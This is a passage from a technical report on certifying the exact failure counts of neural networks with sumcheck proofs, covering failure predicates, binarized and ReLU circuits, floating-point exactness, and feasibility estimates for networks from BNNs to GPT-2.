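An interactive proof is better for a verifier with very little computing power or bandwidth. Judging by blic's tests on quantified formulas, CPCertify can provide one with a modest amount of computation if the decision diagrams for all the gates are small enough. Ordinary sumcheck is harder to justify, because it is feasible only for small n, where a reader may be able to recount instead. For the 40-variable formula, one processor core could repeat the count in about 76 minutes.

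Combining the two methods might give a short proof for a formula that only a compiler can handle. A system such as Jolt could prove that a CPOG checker accepted a certificate, so the reader would not need to see it. At 3 billion processor cycles per second, the median Lean run for a competition formula takes about 47 billion cycles, 47 times as many as the billion-cycle runs for which Jolt's developers reported timings. The Latin squares would take about a million times as many.

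## How is a neural network's failure rate expressed as a count?

A neural network running on a computer turns input bits into output bits by fixed arithmetic, so a logic circuit can do the same. Adding a second circuit that checks the output gives a combined circuit, called the failure predicate, which outputs a single bit that is 1 exactly when the network violates its specification. The exact number of failures is K, the number of inputs for which the failure predicate outputs 1, and sumcheck can verify K like any other count.

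### What has to be fixed first

Nobody can build a failure predicate until four things have exact definitions:

- a finite set of inputs
- a probability distribution on these inputs
- a specification that a circuit can compute
- the network's arithmetic, including every rounding step

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define a failure using two conditions. The precondition selects the inputs of interest, and the postcondition describes the outputs that count as violations. The violation rate is the number of selected inputs that produce violations, divided by the number of selected inputs. In their example, a network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and a negative output is a violation. Rounding each number to two decimal places leaves 101 × 101 = 10,201 inputs. The network violates the specification on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

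A circuit needs seven bits for each of the two numbers, which gives 2^14 = 16,384 bit patterns. Of these, 6,183 represent no input, so the failure predicate has to reject them, and the failure rate is K/10,201 rather than K/16,384.

Each input also needs exactly one bit pattern. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, represent a whole number by how many of several bits are 1. With three bits, the number 1 could be 100, 010 or 001, so a count would include it three times. To speed up a search, Jia and Rinard allow only patterns in which the 1s come first, and this restriction would also prevent the overcounting.

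If all inputs are equally likely, the failure rate follows directly from K. Biased bits and sampling circuits, described earlier, cover other distributions.

The specification can be another program, such as a tax calculation, or a simple rule. For example, Marzari and colleagues use a rule for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. When the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network must not give its highest score to "clear of conflict". Checking this takes only a few numerical comparisons.

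No such circuit exists when correctness depends on human judgement, because nobody can write down a complete rule for whether a photograph shows a cat or whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. A person can label some inputs, but not all 2^n of them.

Researchers often count something related to failures instead. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) start from one input and count the inputs that differ from it in at most a few bits but produce a different output, which a circuit can check. The result is a failure count only if such small changes never change the right answer. Someone could also compare the network's outputs with those of a second network, but the count would then give the exact rate at which the two networks disagree, and both can be wrong.

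### A network that fails on one input

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose someone tries to compute it with two hidden neurons. The first outputs 1 if the sum of the bits is at least 1, and the second outputs 1 if the sum is at least 2. The output neuron outputs 1 when the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

| Sum of the bits | Number of inputs | At least 1 | At least 2 | Network | Parity | Failure |
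|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network fails only on 111. Its multilinear polynomial is

x1 + x2 + x3 − 2(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) + 3x1x2x3

The parity polynomial is the same except that its last coefficient is 4. The network never outputs 1 when the parity is 0, so subtracting the network's polynomial from the parity polynomial gives the failure polynomial, x1x2x3.

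This polynomial is 1 on one input and 0 on the other seven, so K = 1 and the failure probability is 1/8. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1³ = 0.001. A thousand random tests would then have a 37% chance of finding no failure. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the same network fails 72.9% of the time.

In a sumcheck modulo 101 with challenges 10, 7 and 5, an honest prover who claims K = 1 sends the polynomials X, 10X and 70X in turn. The last claim is 70·5 = 350 ≡ 47 (mod 101), which is the value of x1x2x3 at (10, 7, 5). The answer can be read from the simplified polynomial in this example, but for a larger network the verifier works from the circuit and never sees a simplified polynomial.

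Adding a third hidden neuron that outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3 would fix the network. The output neuron would then add the outputs of the first and third hidden neurons, subtract the output of the second, and output 1 if the result is at least 1.

### Binarized neurons as gates

The parity network is a small binarized neural network (BNN). Yang and colleagues define a BNN as a network in which each neuron receives bits, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. The output neuron above has weights +1 and −1 and a bias of −1.

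The minus signs are easy to remove. Since −x equals (NOT x) − 1, a weight of −1 is equivalent to inverting the input and raising the threshold by 1. For example, the condition

x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0

becomes

x1 + (NOT x2) + x3 ≥ 2

This neuron computes the majority of x1, NOT x2, and x3. In general, a BNN neuron checks whether at least k of its inputs are 1, after inverting some of them. A circuit can do this by adding the bits and comparing the sum with k.

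The basic component for adding bits is the full adder, which replaces three bits of the same place value with their two-bit sum. If all three are 1, for example, it outputs 11, which is 3 in binary. A half adder does the same for two bits. To add 100 bits, the circuit applies full adders to groups of three until one bit worth 1 is left, using a half adder when only two remain. It then does the same with the bits worth 2, and so on. This takes 93 full adders and 4 half adders and produces a seven-bit number.

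*Cirbo* (Averkov, Belova and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full adder takes seven AND and OR gates if NOT gates are free. A half adder takes three. Summing 100 bits with 93 full adders and 4 half adders therefore takes 93 × 7 + 4 × 3 = 663 gates.

The comparison adds very little. If s6 to s0 are the bits of the sum, from most to least significant, the sum is at least 50 exactly when

s6 OR (s5 AND s4 AND (s3 OR s2 OR s1))

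is 1, because 50 is 32 + 16 + 2. This takes five gates, for a total of 668. A layer of 100 such neurons takes about 67,000 gates, and the 10,000-gate circuit in the estimates of proving time has room for only 14 of them.

XOR gates, which output 1 if exactly one of their two inputs is 1, make the circuit smaller. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) proves that 4.5n − 2m gates are enough to add n bits into an m-bit sum if every type of two-input gate is available, which is 436 gates for 100 bits. The polynomial for XOR is a + b − 2ab, which has degree 1 in each input, like those for AND and OR. A GKR prover therefore needs about as much computation for an XOR gate as for an AND or OR gate.

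Field elements can be added directly, without an adder, but the threshold test then needs a polynomial that is 0 at the sums from 0 to k − 1 and 1 at those from k to 100. The degree of this polynomial can be as high as 100. Degrees multiply from one layer of neurons to the next, so two layers could reach a degree of 10,000.

BNNs usually include batch normalization, a non-binary step that multiplies each neuron's sum by one real number and adds another before the threshold test. Jia and Rinard absorb both numbers into the threshold. For example, 0.37·s − 5.2 ≥ 0 when s is at least about 14.05. Since s is a whole number, this is the same as s ≥ 15. If the multiplier is negative, the test becomes "at most" instead of "at least".

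Jia and Rinard also round the input pixels to a fixed grid, such as 256 levels, and keep the final scores as numbers so that the network can choose the class with the highest score. They use the same multiplier for every class, so comparing two scores is another threshold test on bits. The failure predicate outputs 1 if any wrong class scores higher than the right one.

### ReLU neurons

Most networks use neurons with numerical outputs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To build one from gates, we first turn all numbers into integers by multiplying them by a fixed scale, such as 16. The integer 12 then represents 0.75 and 8 represents 0.5.

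Computers usually write negative integers in two's complement, in which the first bit has a negative place value. With four bits, the place values are −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0101 is 5 and 1101 is −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The first bit is called the sign bit because it is 1 exactly when the number is negative.

*Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* (2026) builds circuits for whole networks out of a few operations on such integers:

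- To add two numbers, the circuit uses a fixed number of gates for each bit position.
- To multiply by a fixed weight, it adds shifted copies. For example, 6x is 4x + 2x, and multiplying by 4 or 2 only moves the bits to the left.
- To apply ReLU, it keeps all the bits if the sign bit is 0 and replaces them with zeros otherwise. This takes one AND gate per bit.

*Jolt Atlas* (2026), a system for proving that a network ran correctly, expresses ReLU(x) as (1 − b)·x, where b is the sign bit of x.

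Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. In the example, 12 × 8 = 96 represents 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 on a scale of 256. Dropping the last four bits gives 6, which represents 0.375 on the original scale of 16. Dropping bits takes no gates, but it rounds the number down unless the dropped bits are all 0. The failure predicate therefore has to drop bits at the same points as the real network.

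A ReLU neuron needs a much larger circuit than a binarized one. Suppose it has 100 eight-bit inputs and its weights average four 1s in binary. The circuit then has to add 400 shifted copies of the inputs, which contain 3,200 bits in total. Each full adder reduces the number of bits by one, so the neuron needs about 3,200 full adders, or 22,000 gates. That is more than 30 times as many as the binarized neuron needs.

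Systems that prove a single run of a network avoid most of this work by calculating with field elements. In *Bionetta* (2025), which proves statements about networks whose weights are public, adding numbers and multiplying them by fixed weights adds no work to the proof. Almost all the work comes from ReLU, because field elements have no sign to test. The prover therefore supplies the bits of each number, and the verifier checks that they are 0 or 1 and represent the right number. This is harder for a count, because the prover would have to supply these bits for all 2^n inputs, whereas a Boolean circuit computes them itself.

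Integer circuits can also express a network's average output as a count. Flipping the sign bit of a signed B-bit output and reading the result as an unsigned binary number adds 2^(B−1), which makes every output nonnegative. *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT* then adds an extra input t and counts the input assignments for which t is smaller than the shifted output, as in the earlier construction for sums of field elements.

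For example, suppose a network outputs x1 − x2 as a two-bit number. Its four outputs are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and adding 2 to each gives 2, 1, 3 and 2. These sum to 8, which is the count, so the average output is 8/4 − 2 = 0. The same method gives a network's exact average error when its output is compared with a numerical target.

### Counting failures is #P-complete

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violations of a ReLU network is #P-complete, even when every input is 0 or 1. A neural network's structure therefore does not, in general, make its failures easier to count than the accepting inputs of an arbitrary circuit.

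The problem is in #P because running the network once checks one input. To show that it is as hard as any problem in #P, they adapt a proof by Katz and colleagues from 2017 that finding a single violation is NP-complete. The proof turns any formula with at most three variables per clause into a network:

- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with the literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 otherwise.
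- The network's output is the sum of these values over all clauses.

If the formula has m clauses, the network outputs m exactly when the input satisfies all of them. The specification forbids an output of m, so the number of violations equals the number of satisfying assignments.

Majority, for example, is the formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3). The network for it computes

3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x3) − ReLU(1 − x2 − x3)

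On input 100, the last clause fails and the output is 2. The output is 3 on 011, 101, 110 and 111, so the network has four violations, the same count as for majority.

Counting is hard even for these networks, which have only one hidden layer. The same construction works for BNNs in which a neuron may ignore some inputs. Each clause becomes a hidden neuron that outputs 1 exactly when at least one of its three literals is 1, and the output neuron outputs 1 exactly when all m hidden neurons do.

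Like other results of this kind, the theorem is about the hardest cases. Counting can be easy for particular networks, including some with an enormous number of possible inputs.

### Why floating-point networks have no single failure count

Most networks calculate in floating point, which stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of adding 10^30, −10^30 and 1. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But adding −10^30 and 1 first gives −10^30, because rounding removes the 1, and adding 10^30 then gives 0.

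If a neuron outputs 1 when this sum is at least 1, its output depends on the order of addition. The same weights can therefore fail on an input on one machine but not on another.

On a GPU, the order usually depends on the software and the shapes of the arrays it processes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports only one source of genuine randomness in its experiments, a type of operation in which parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish. But the array shapes can change between requests. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that modern servers keep changing which requests they process together, so language models can give substantially different answers even when they always choose the most likely next word.

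A program can also be deterministic without being reproducible, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) emphasizes. A deterministic program always gives the same result on the same machine, but may give a different result on another model of GPU. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, does not guarantee identical bits across GPU architectures.

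A failure predicate can still include floating-point arithmetic, because processors do that with logic gates too. But the circuit has to fix the order of additions in every sum, so the count applies only to software and hardware that add in the same order.

Ignoring rounding would make the certificate unreliable. Jia and Rinard note that exact verifiers for real-valued networks generally don't model floating-point rounding, and that attackers can exploit this omission to find inputs that fool a network the verifier has declared robust. Integer sums avoid this problem as long as the numbers fit in the available bits, because the order of addition then doesn't affect the result.

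### When float32 is exact

Some floating-point networks behave exactly like integer networks. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple condition for this in float32, the standard 32-bit format. The paper uses the condition to certify networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a task description, without training.

Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but not 2^24 + 1. It calculates a network exactly if the weights, inputs and biases are all whole numbers and, for every neuron and every input, the absolute values of the neuron's bias and of the products in its sum add up to at most 2^24.

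Whatever the order of addition, every partial sum is a whole number whose absolute value is at most that total. Float32 can represent it, so rounding leaves it unchanged. Each layer therefore passes exact whole numbers to the next. The argument also works for multiples of a fixed binary fraction such as 1/16, as long as the exponents stay within float32's range. The sum of 10^30, −10^30 and 1 fails the condition by a wide margin.

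An integer circuit that satisfies the condition has the same outputs as the float32 network, and therefore the same failure count K. Ordinary quantized networks can satisfy it. If the inputs are at most 255 and the weights at most 127 in absolute value, each product is at most 32,385, so a neuron without a bias can have up to 518 inputs and still satisfy the condition.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 15 networks and proved 12 of them exact on every input in a stated domain. Six of these are:

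| Task | Inputs covered | Method | Largest total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 | Run every input | 1,279 | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Run every input | 1,297,920 | 8 s |
| Internet routing | 2^32 addresses | Run 2^20 patterns | 131,072 | 23 s |
| Card-number checksum | 10^16 digit strings | Dynamic programming | 44,405 | 0.1 s |
| Validity of a filled Sudoku | 9^81 grids | Compare weights with a template | 2,435 | Under 1 s |
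| Check in chess | Boards that meet basic rules | Automated logical proof | 78,085 | 63 s |

The arithmetic unit performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, which gives 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 inputs. The routing network's weights and specification use at most 20 of the 32 address bits, so each of the 2^20 patterns covers 4,096 addresses.

The card-number network checks the Luhn checksum, which detects typing errors in payment card numbers. Each of the 16 digits adds between 0 and 9 to a total, and a valid number has a total divisible by 10. Only 145 totals are possible, from 0 to 144. Dynamic programming processes the digits one at a time and tracks the distinct states the network can reach, instead of the 10^16 strings that lead to them. It could also count failures by storing the number of strings that lead to each state.

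An exact network has K = 0. In the first version of the day-of-week network, the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, so the answer for every date was off by one day. Correcting that constant reduced the failure rate from 100% to zero.

Most errors are harder to find. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights, 20,000 random tests missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact, while their exact methods found all of them.

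For weights such as 0.01, which have no short binary form, the study instead calculated an upper limit on the rounding error. The network that reads Roman numerals has a total error of at most 0.0088, far below the 0.5 that would change the nearest whole number. A tax network's result was not exact but was always within $1.90 of the correct tax. The other two networks decode noisy signals and detect motion. Even the best possible answer is sometimes wrong in these tasks, so the study compared the networks with the statistical optimum.

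Each of 30 new specifications then went to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, which was not allowed to test its network. On the first attempt, 25 of the networks were provably exact. The other five calculated taxes and were off by at most 11 cents at every whole dollar up to $2 million. The open model Qwen3.8-27B met the study's standard on 23 of the 30 tasks, or 25 with more thinking time and the chance to correct programming errors.

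The guarantee no longer holds if any part of the calculation uses lower precision. This can happen when software automatically switches to 16-bit formats or uses the TF32 mode of Nvidia's GPUs. The guarantee also fails for some fast convolution methods, such as Winograd and FFT, because they calculate different intermediate values. One of the certified networks finds shortest paths by starting at 4,096 and subtracting the length of each step. In float32 it is correct for all distances up to 4,096. In float16, numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 4,096 − 5 = 4,091 is rounded and the network is wrong from the first step.

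A certified network is also "only as correct as its specification", as Bhattacharjee and colleagues put it. Their method would certify a network against an outdated tax schedule just as it would against the current one. It also gives no protection outside the stated domain. For example, the day-of-week network returns a weekday for 30 February.

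## For which networks would such a certificate be feasible and useful?

Ordinary sumcheck is useful when the prover can count the failures but the checker can't run the failure predicate on every input. Both conditions depend on S·2^n, the number of gate evaluations in an exhaustive count.

### Where enumeration ends

A processor core that evaluates each gate on 64 inputs at once gets through about 1.7 × 10^16 gate evaluations a day. At the GPU speeds that Narang and colleagues measured, 1,000 H100s could prove counts with between 5.9 × 10^17 and 2.5 × 10^18 gate evaluations in 30 days. These budgets limit the number of input bits as follows:

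| Gates | Recount on one core in a day | Proof on 1,000 GPUs in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 bits | 49 to 51 bits |
| 10,000 | 40 bits | 45 to 47 bits |
| 100,000 | 37 bits | 42 to 44 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 33 bits | 39 to 41 bits |

If the checker has plenty of time, a data centre full of GPUs adds only five to eight input bits. It adds more if the checker has little time, because in one second the core can handle only 24 input bits for a 10,000-gate circuit.

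The GPU limits are optimistic because they assume that moving data takes no time. For larger domains, a prover has to exploit structure in the network.

### A binarized network with 40 inputs

A BNN with 40 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and one output neuron has about 10,500 gates if its neurons are built from adders, at about 255 gates each. A simple specification adds few more. One core can run the network on all 2^40 inputs in about 17 hours, whereas a GKR proof would take one GPU between 4.5 and 19 months.

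Most of that effort goes into building sums out of gates. Recent provers for neural networks avoid this with a lookup argument, which proves that every entry in a long list also appears in a fixed table. A prover could add a neuron's inputs as field elements and look up the result in a table that lists whether each possible sum reaches the threshold. The network would then need 41 lookups per input instead of 10,500 gates.

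*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a sumcheck-based prover for language models that makes 431 billion lookups in 253 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 41 × 2^40 lookups would take about seven hours. This would require about 105 proofs of the size Solberg reports, totaling 26 GB and taking 47 minutes to check on one core. By the same calculation, 1,000 GPUs could reach 56 input bits in a month. These estimates are rough because Solberg measured the rate on transformers, and a prover designed for counting could be much faster or slower.

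Decision diagrams have a mixed record on such networks. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) built BDDs for BNNs that classify black-and-white images of handwritten digits, shrunk to between 9 and 784 pixels. For a network with 36 pixels and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, the tool covered the whole input space in about three hours (10,925 seconds) and used 153 million nodes. For a network with 64 pixels and only ten hidden neurons, it did not finish within eight hours.

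The 36-pixel network would need roughly 5,000 gates, so a core evaluating 64 inputs at a time could run it on all 2^36 inputs in about half an hour, which is faster than the diagrams were. CPCertify could turn a BDD count into an interactive proof, but it needs a diagram for every gate, so it would have no advantage over brute force on this network either. The network was also not worth certifying, since it recognised only 27% of the test digits.

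### A binary image with 784 pixels

There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. No prover can go through them all. Almost all of them look like random noise, so a network's failure rate over the whole domain would be a poor estimate of its failure rate on handwritten digits.

An exact count over the whole domain is still possible for very simple networks. If a BNN has one hidden layer, a program can process the pixels one at a time and count how many images lead to each combination of running sums in the hidden neurons. Two hidden neurons give at most 785² = 616,225 combinations, which is easy to track, but ten could give about 10^29.

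Zhang and colleagues had more success with small neighbourhoods of real images. For a given test image, they counted the misclassified images that differ from it in at most r pixels. For r = 6 and 784 pixels, a neighbourhood contains about 3.2 × 10^14 images. On a network with hidden layers of 30, 50, 50 and 50 neurons, which classified 88% of test images correctly, building the BDDs took 238 seconds on average. As a circuit, this network would have around 200,000 gates, so running it on every image in the neighbourhood would take one core about ten years.

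Structure helps here because the neighbourhood has a small diagram, and the tool restricts every layer of the network to that neighbourhood. On eight networks with ten images each, it handled all 80 cases at r = 4, but only 75 at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6.

A circuit for CPCertify could apply the same restriction. It would first test whether the image lies in the neighbourhood, then AND each pixel with the result. Outside the neighbourhood the network would receive only zeros, so every gate would have a constant output there, which should keep the diagrams small. The count is also well below 2^61 − 1, the prime that blic uses. This looks like the most promising way to certify an exact failure count for a network of this size, but it would need testing.

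### Approximate counts with certificates

Most work on larger BNNs uses approximate rather than exact counts. An approximate counter adds random conditions to a formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If m conditions leave s solutions, the estimate is s·2^m.

Approximate counters usually give a loose guarantee. With the standard settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. If the estimated failure rate is 1%, the true rate should be between 0.56% and 1.8%, with up to a 20% chance that it falls outside that range. When Zhang and colleagues compared an earlier approximate counter, NPAQ, with their exact results, 89 of 115 estimates (77%) were within the factor of 1.8, slightly below the guaranteed 80%.

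Yang and colleagues added certificates that a formally verified program can check. A certificate lists the solutions that remain after the random conditions are applied and proves that there are no others. Their tools produced and checked certificates for 827 (86%) of 960 robustness questions about BNNs, compared with 41 (4%) for the best earlier method. That method translated each neuron into clauses with many extra variables, and its certificates had to record a value for each variable. The new tools treat a neuron as a single condition.

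Developing the certificates also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing had missed. The exact counter Ganak finished 424 of the 960 questions but produced no certificates. Certified results are available for about twice as many questions, but they give a range instead of a single number, and the check still assumes that the conditions were random.

### Networks with a few numerical inputs

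For ReLU networks, the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violations and any safe inputs. If it contains both, the counter cuts the region in half and checks each half. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

The method also timed out on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. A randomised version instead gave a range for the violation rate, which for one of these networks was 2.35% to 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence, after four hours. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) likewise replaces an exact list of safe regions with a probabilistic estimate, because the exact method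 soon becomes infeasible.

Brute force can be feasible if the inputs are coarse. With 8 bits for each of its five inputs, ACAS Xu has 2^40 possible input combinations. The network has about 13,000 weights, so running it on every combination takes about 2.9 × 10^16 additions and multiplications. A GPU performing 10^14 operations per second would need about five minutes.

Proving time depends heavily on how the prover represents the arithmetic. With about 11,000 gates per neuron, a gate-by-gate proof would take 1,000 GPUs between six weeks and six months. If each neuron needed three lookups instead, the proof would take one GPU about a week at Sable's rate. Two more bits per input would multiply each of these times by 1,024.

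### A language model on every two-token prompt

GPT-2 is an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words. There are therefore 50,257² = 2,525,766,049 possible two-token prompts. A prompt could count as a failure if the model's most likely next token is on a list of banned words.

The smallest version has 124 million weights and needs about 250 million operations per token. Processing 5.05 billion tokens therefore takes 1.25 × 10^18 operations, or about three and a half hours on the same GPU. A proof built from AND and OR gates is infeasible because, at 220 gates per weight, it would cover more than 50 times as many gate evaluations as 1,000 GPUs could prove in a month.

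Provers designed for language models are much faster, and their speed has risen sharply. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected published figures and made their own measurements. The oldest system for large models in their collection, zkLLM from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The table combines their figures with Solberg's:

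| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 3.3 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 41 to 65 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | 111 |

The systems differ in security, precision and what they prove. By default, Anthropic's FlashProve checks only one output token per 1,024-token window, while Sable checks every token of a reply. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

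At the speed of the CPU provers, covering all two-token prompts would take about 50 years on one server. Proving each prompt separately would take 4,800 years at one minute per prompt. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for GPT-2 with 16 tokens, and only a 1.8-fold increase in time between 4 and 32 tokens, so very short prompts save little time.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine takes to run the model. At that ratio, GPT-2 would take six or seven days on one GPU. The real figure is probably higher because GPT-2 has narrow layers, so more of its work is in non-linear steps, which take sumcheck much longer than multiplication by weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, the linear layers take 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights, and softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, takes more than half.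 If the time grows with the number and width of the layers instead of the number of weights, Sable's timings suggest about 25 days for GPT-2.

A single GPU could therefore prove the model's answers to every two-token prompt in one to four weeks. Checking the proofs is harder. There would be about 308,000 of them, each covering 8,192 prompts. Even if their size and checking time fell in proportion to the number of layers, from 64 in Qwen2.5-32B to 12 in GPT-2, the proofs would take up 14 TB and one core would need 18 days to check them. A checker with the weights and a GPU could get the answers faster by running the model, which would take three and a half hours.

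Recursion, in which a second proof shows that the first ones are valid, could compress all this into a small proof. Solberg estimates that the first layer of recursion would add about 10% to the work of proving, but has so far built only the part that proves hash computations.

The certificate would also apply only to an integer version of the model. On a standard text collection, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B outputs the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. If the original fails on one prompt in a million, an exact count of the integer version's failures may be far from the original's count. The certificate would therefore be of little use unless the provider deployed the integer version.

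### Shorter proofs that give weaker bounds

An explanation of how a network works can replace some of the enumeration. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They could run each model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs. The average accuracy was 99.92%, or about 13,400 failures per model.

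The researchers then examined how the models solve the task. Each model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, and the model copies the number it attends to most. This let them check a much smaller set of sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, and assume the worst about everything their explanation left out.

| Method | Operations | Accuracy established | Failure rate |
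|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | At least 95.3% | At most 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2^21 | At least 70.2% | At most 29.8% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, but its upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 60 times the true rate. The bound is loose because of small parts of the model that look like noise. Their combined effect is harmless in practice, but without an explanation of them, the bound must allow for all their errors adding up.

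For this task, anyone with a GPU can compute the exact figure, so sumcheck adds nothing. The short proofs become useful for longer sequences. With ten numbers there are 2^60 inputs, too many to enumerate, but the computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the length, so it is about six times that for four numbers. The short proofs give an upper bound on the failure rate, which is often what a user needs.

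### What published systems have certified

No published system appears to have used sumcheck to certify a neural network's exact failure count over a complete input domain. The closest results concern lists of test examples. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) includes zkCNN, a system for proving the predictions and accuracy of convolutional networks. Solberg describes zkCNN's method as sumcheck-based. Proving accuracy on a test set certifies an exact number of errors, but only for the images in that set.

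Other systems do the same with different methods. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes zkDT, which proved the accuracy of a 23-level decision tree on 5,000 images in 250 seconds. The proof was 287 KB and revealed neither the tree nor the images.

A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs without counting. CROWN calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, which can show that the region contains no failures. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves that this calculation is correct while keeping the weights secret. For a network with two layers of 20 neurons, the proof took 22.8 seconds, about 175,000 times as long as the calculation itself (0.00013 seconds). When the bounds are tight enough, this method certifies K = 0 for domains too large to enumerate, but it can't produce a count when failures exist.

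### When a rerun is not enough

If the weights are public, a trusted rerun is cheaper than a proof in all of these cases. For the 40-input BNN, it costs about a dollar at typical cloud prices. The checker can also hire two contractors without knowing which to trust, as long as at least one is honest. If they report different counts, the checker asks both for the counts over the two halves of the domain, picks a half on which they disagree, and repeats the process on that half. After 40 steps, one input is left, and the checker runs the network on it to find out who was wrong. Halving the domain fails with a single prover because there is no second set of counts to show which half contains the error.

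Xia and colleagues list this kind of replicated computation among the alternatives to proofs, along with secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Another alternative is a statistical check, which can take less computation than a proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values in a run and then reveals a random path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM took 388 seconds, but the check relies on an assumption about how much other models' values would differ.

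A proof is mainly worth producing when the weights are secret, because outsiders then can't rerun the computation themselves. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) propose attaching proofs to the test results of closed models, since users currently have to trust the developer's figures. A developer could attach a proof to a failure count in the same way. For the 40-input BNN, the developer could publish the layout and the specification, and commit to the 1,640 weights and the thresholds without revealing them. This would remove much of the doubt about what the secret circuit computes, because everything else would be public.

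The proof must then hide the weights. FlashProve's proof hides them, but Sable's does not. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model, far fewer than the 308,000 needed for the two-token prompts.

A proof is also easier to justify when many people want to check the count. With gates, proving a count takes a GPU 200 to 850 times as long as recounting takes one core, so a proof is worthwhile only if hundreds or thousands of people would otherwise recount. With lookups, the estimated seven hours for the BNN would cost about $18 at the GPU price Solberg quotes, and a few dozen checkers might be enough. A proof also makes sense when an untrusted contractor works alone and a second, independent contractor is hard to hire.

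Often, though, the exact count isn't needed. If a network passes 4,603 random tests, we can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. When the weights are secret, the company can commit to the model before receiving the random inputs, then prove the model's results on them. For GPT-2 with two-token prompts, these tests would fit in a single proof of the size Solberg timed. Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with the same confidence takes 4.6 billion tests, which is more than the number of two-token prompts, so testing every prompt is simpler.

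### What a certified rate leaves open

A count weights all inputs in the domain equally unless the circuit includes another distribution. If some inputs are up to 100 times as common in use as in the certified distribution, the true failure rate can be up to 100 times the certified one. An attacker can raise the rate further by choosing a failing input every time. Only K = 0 avoids this problem, because a network with no failures in the domain has a failure rate of zero under every distribution over that domain.

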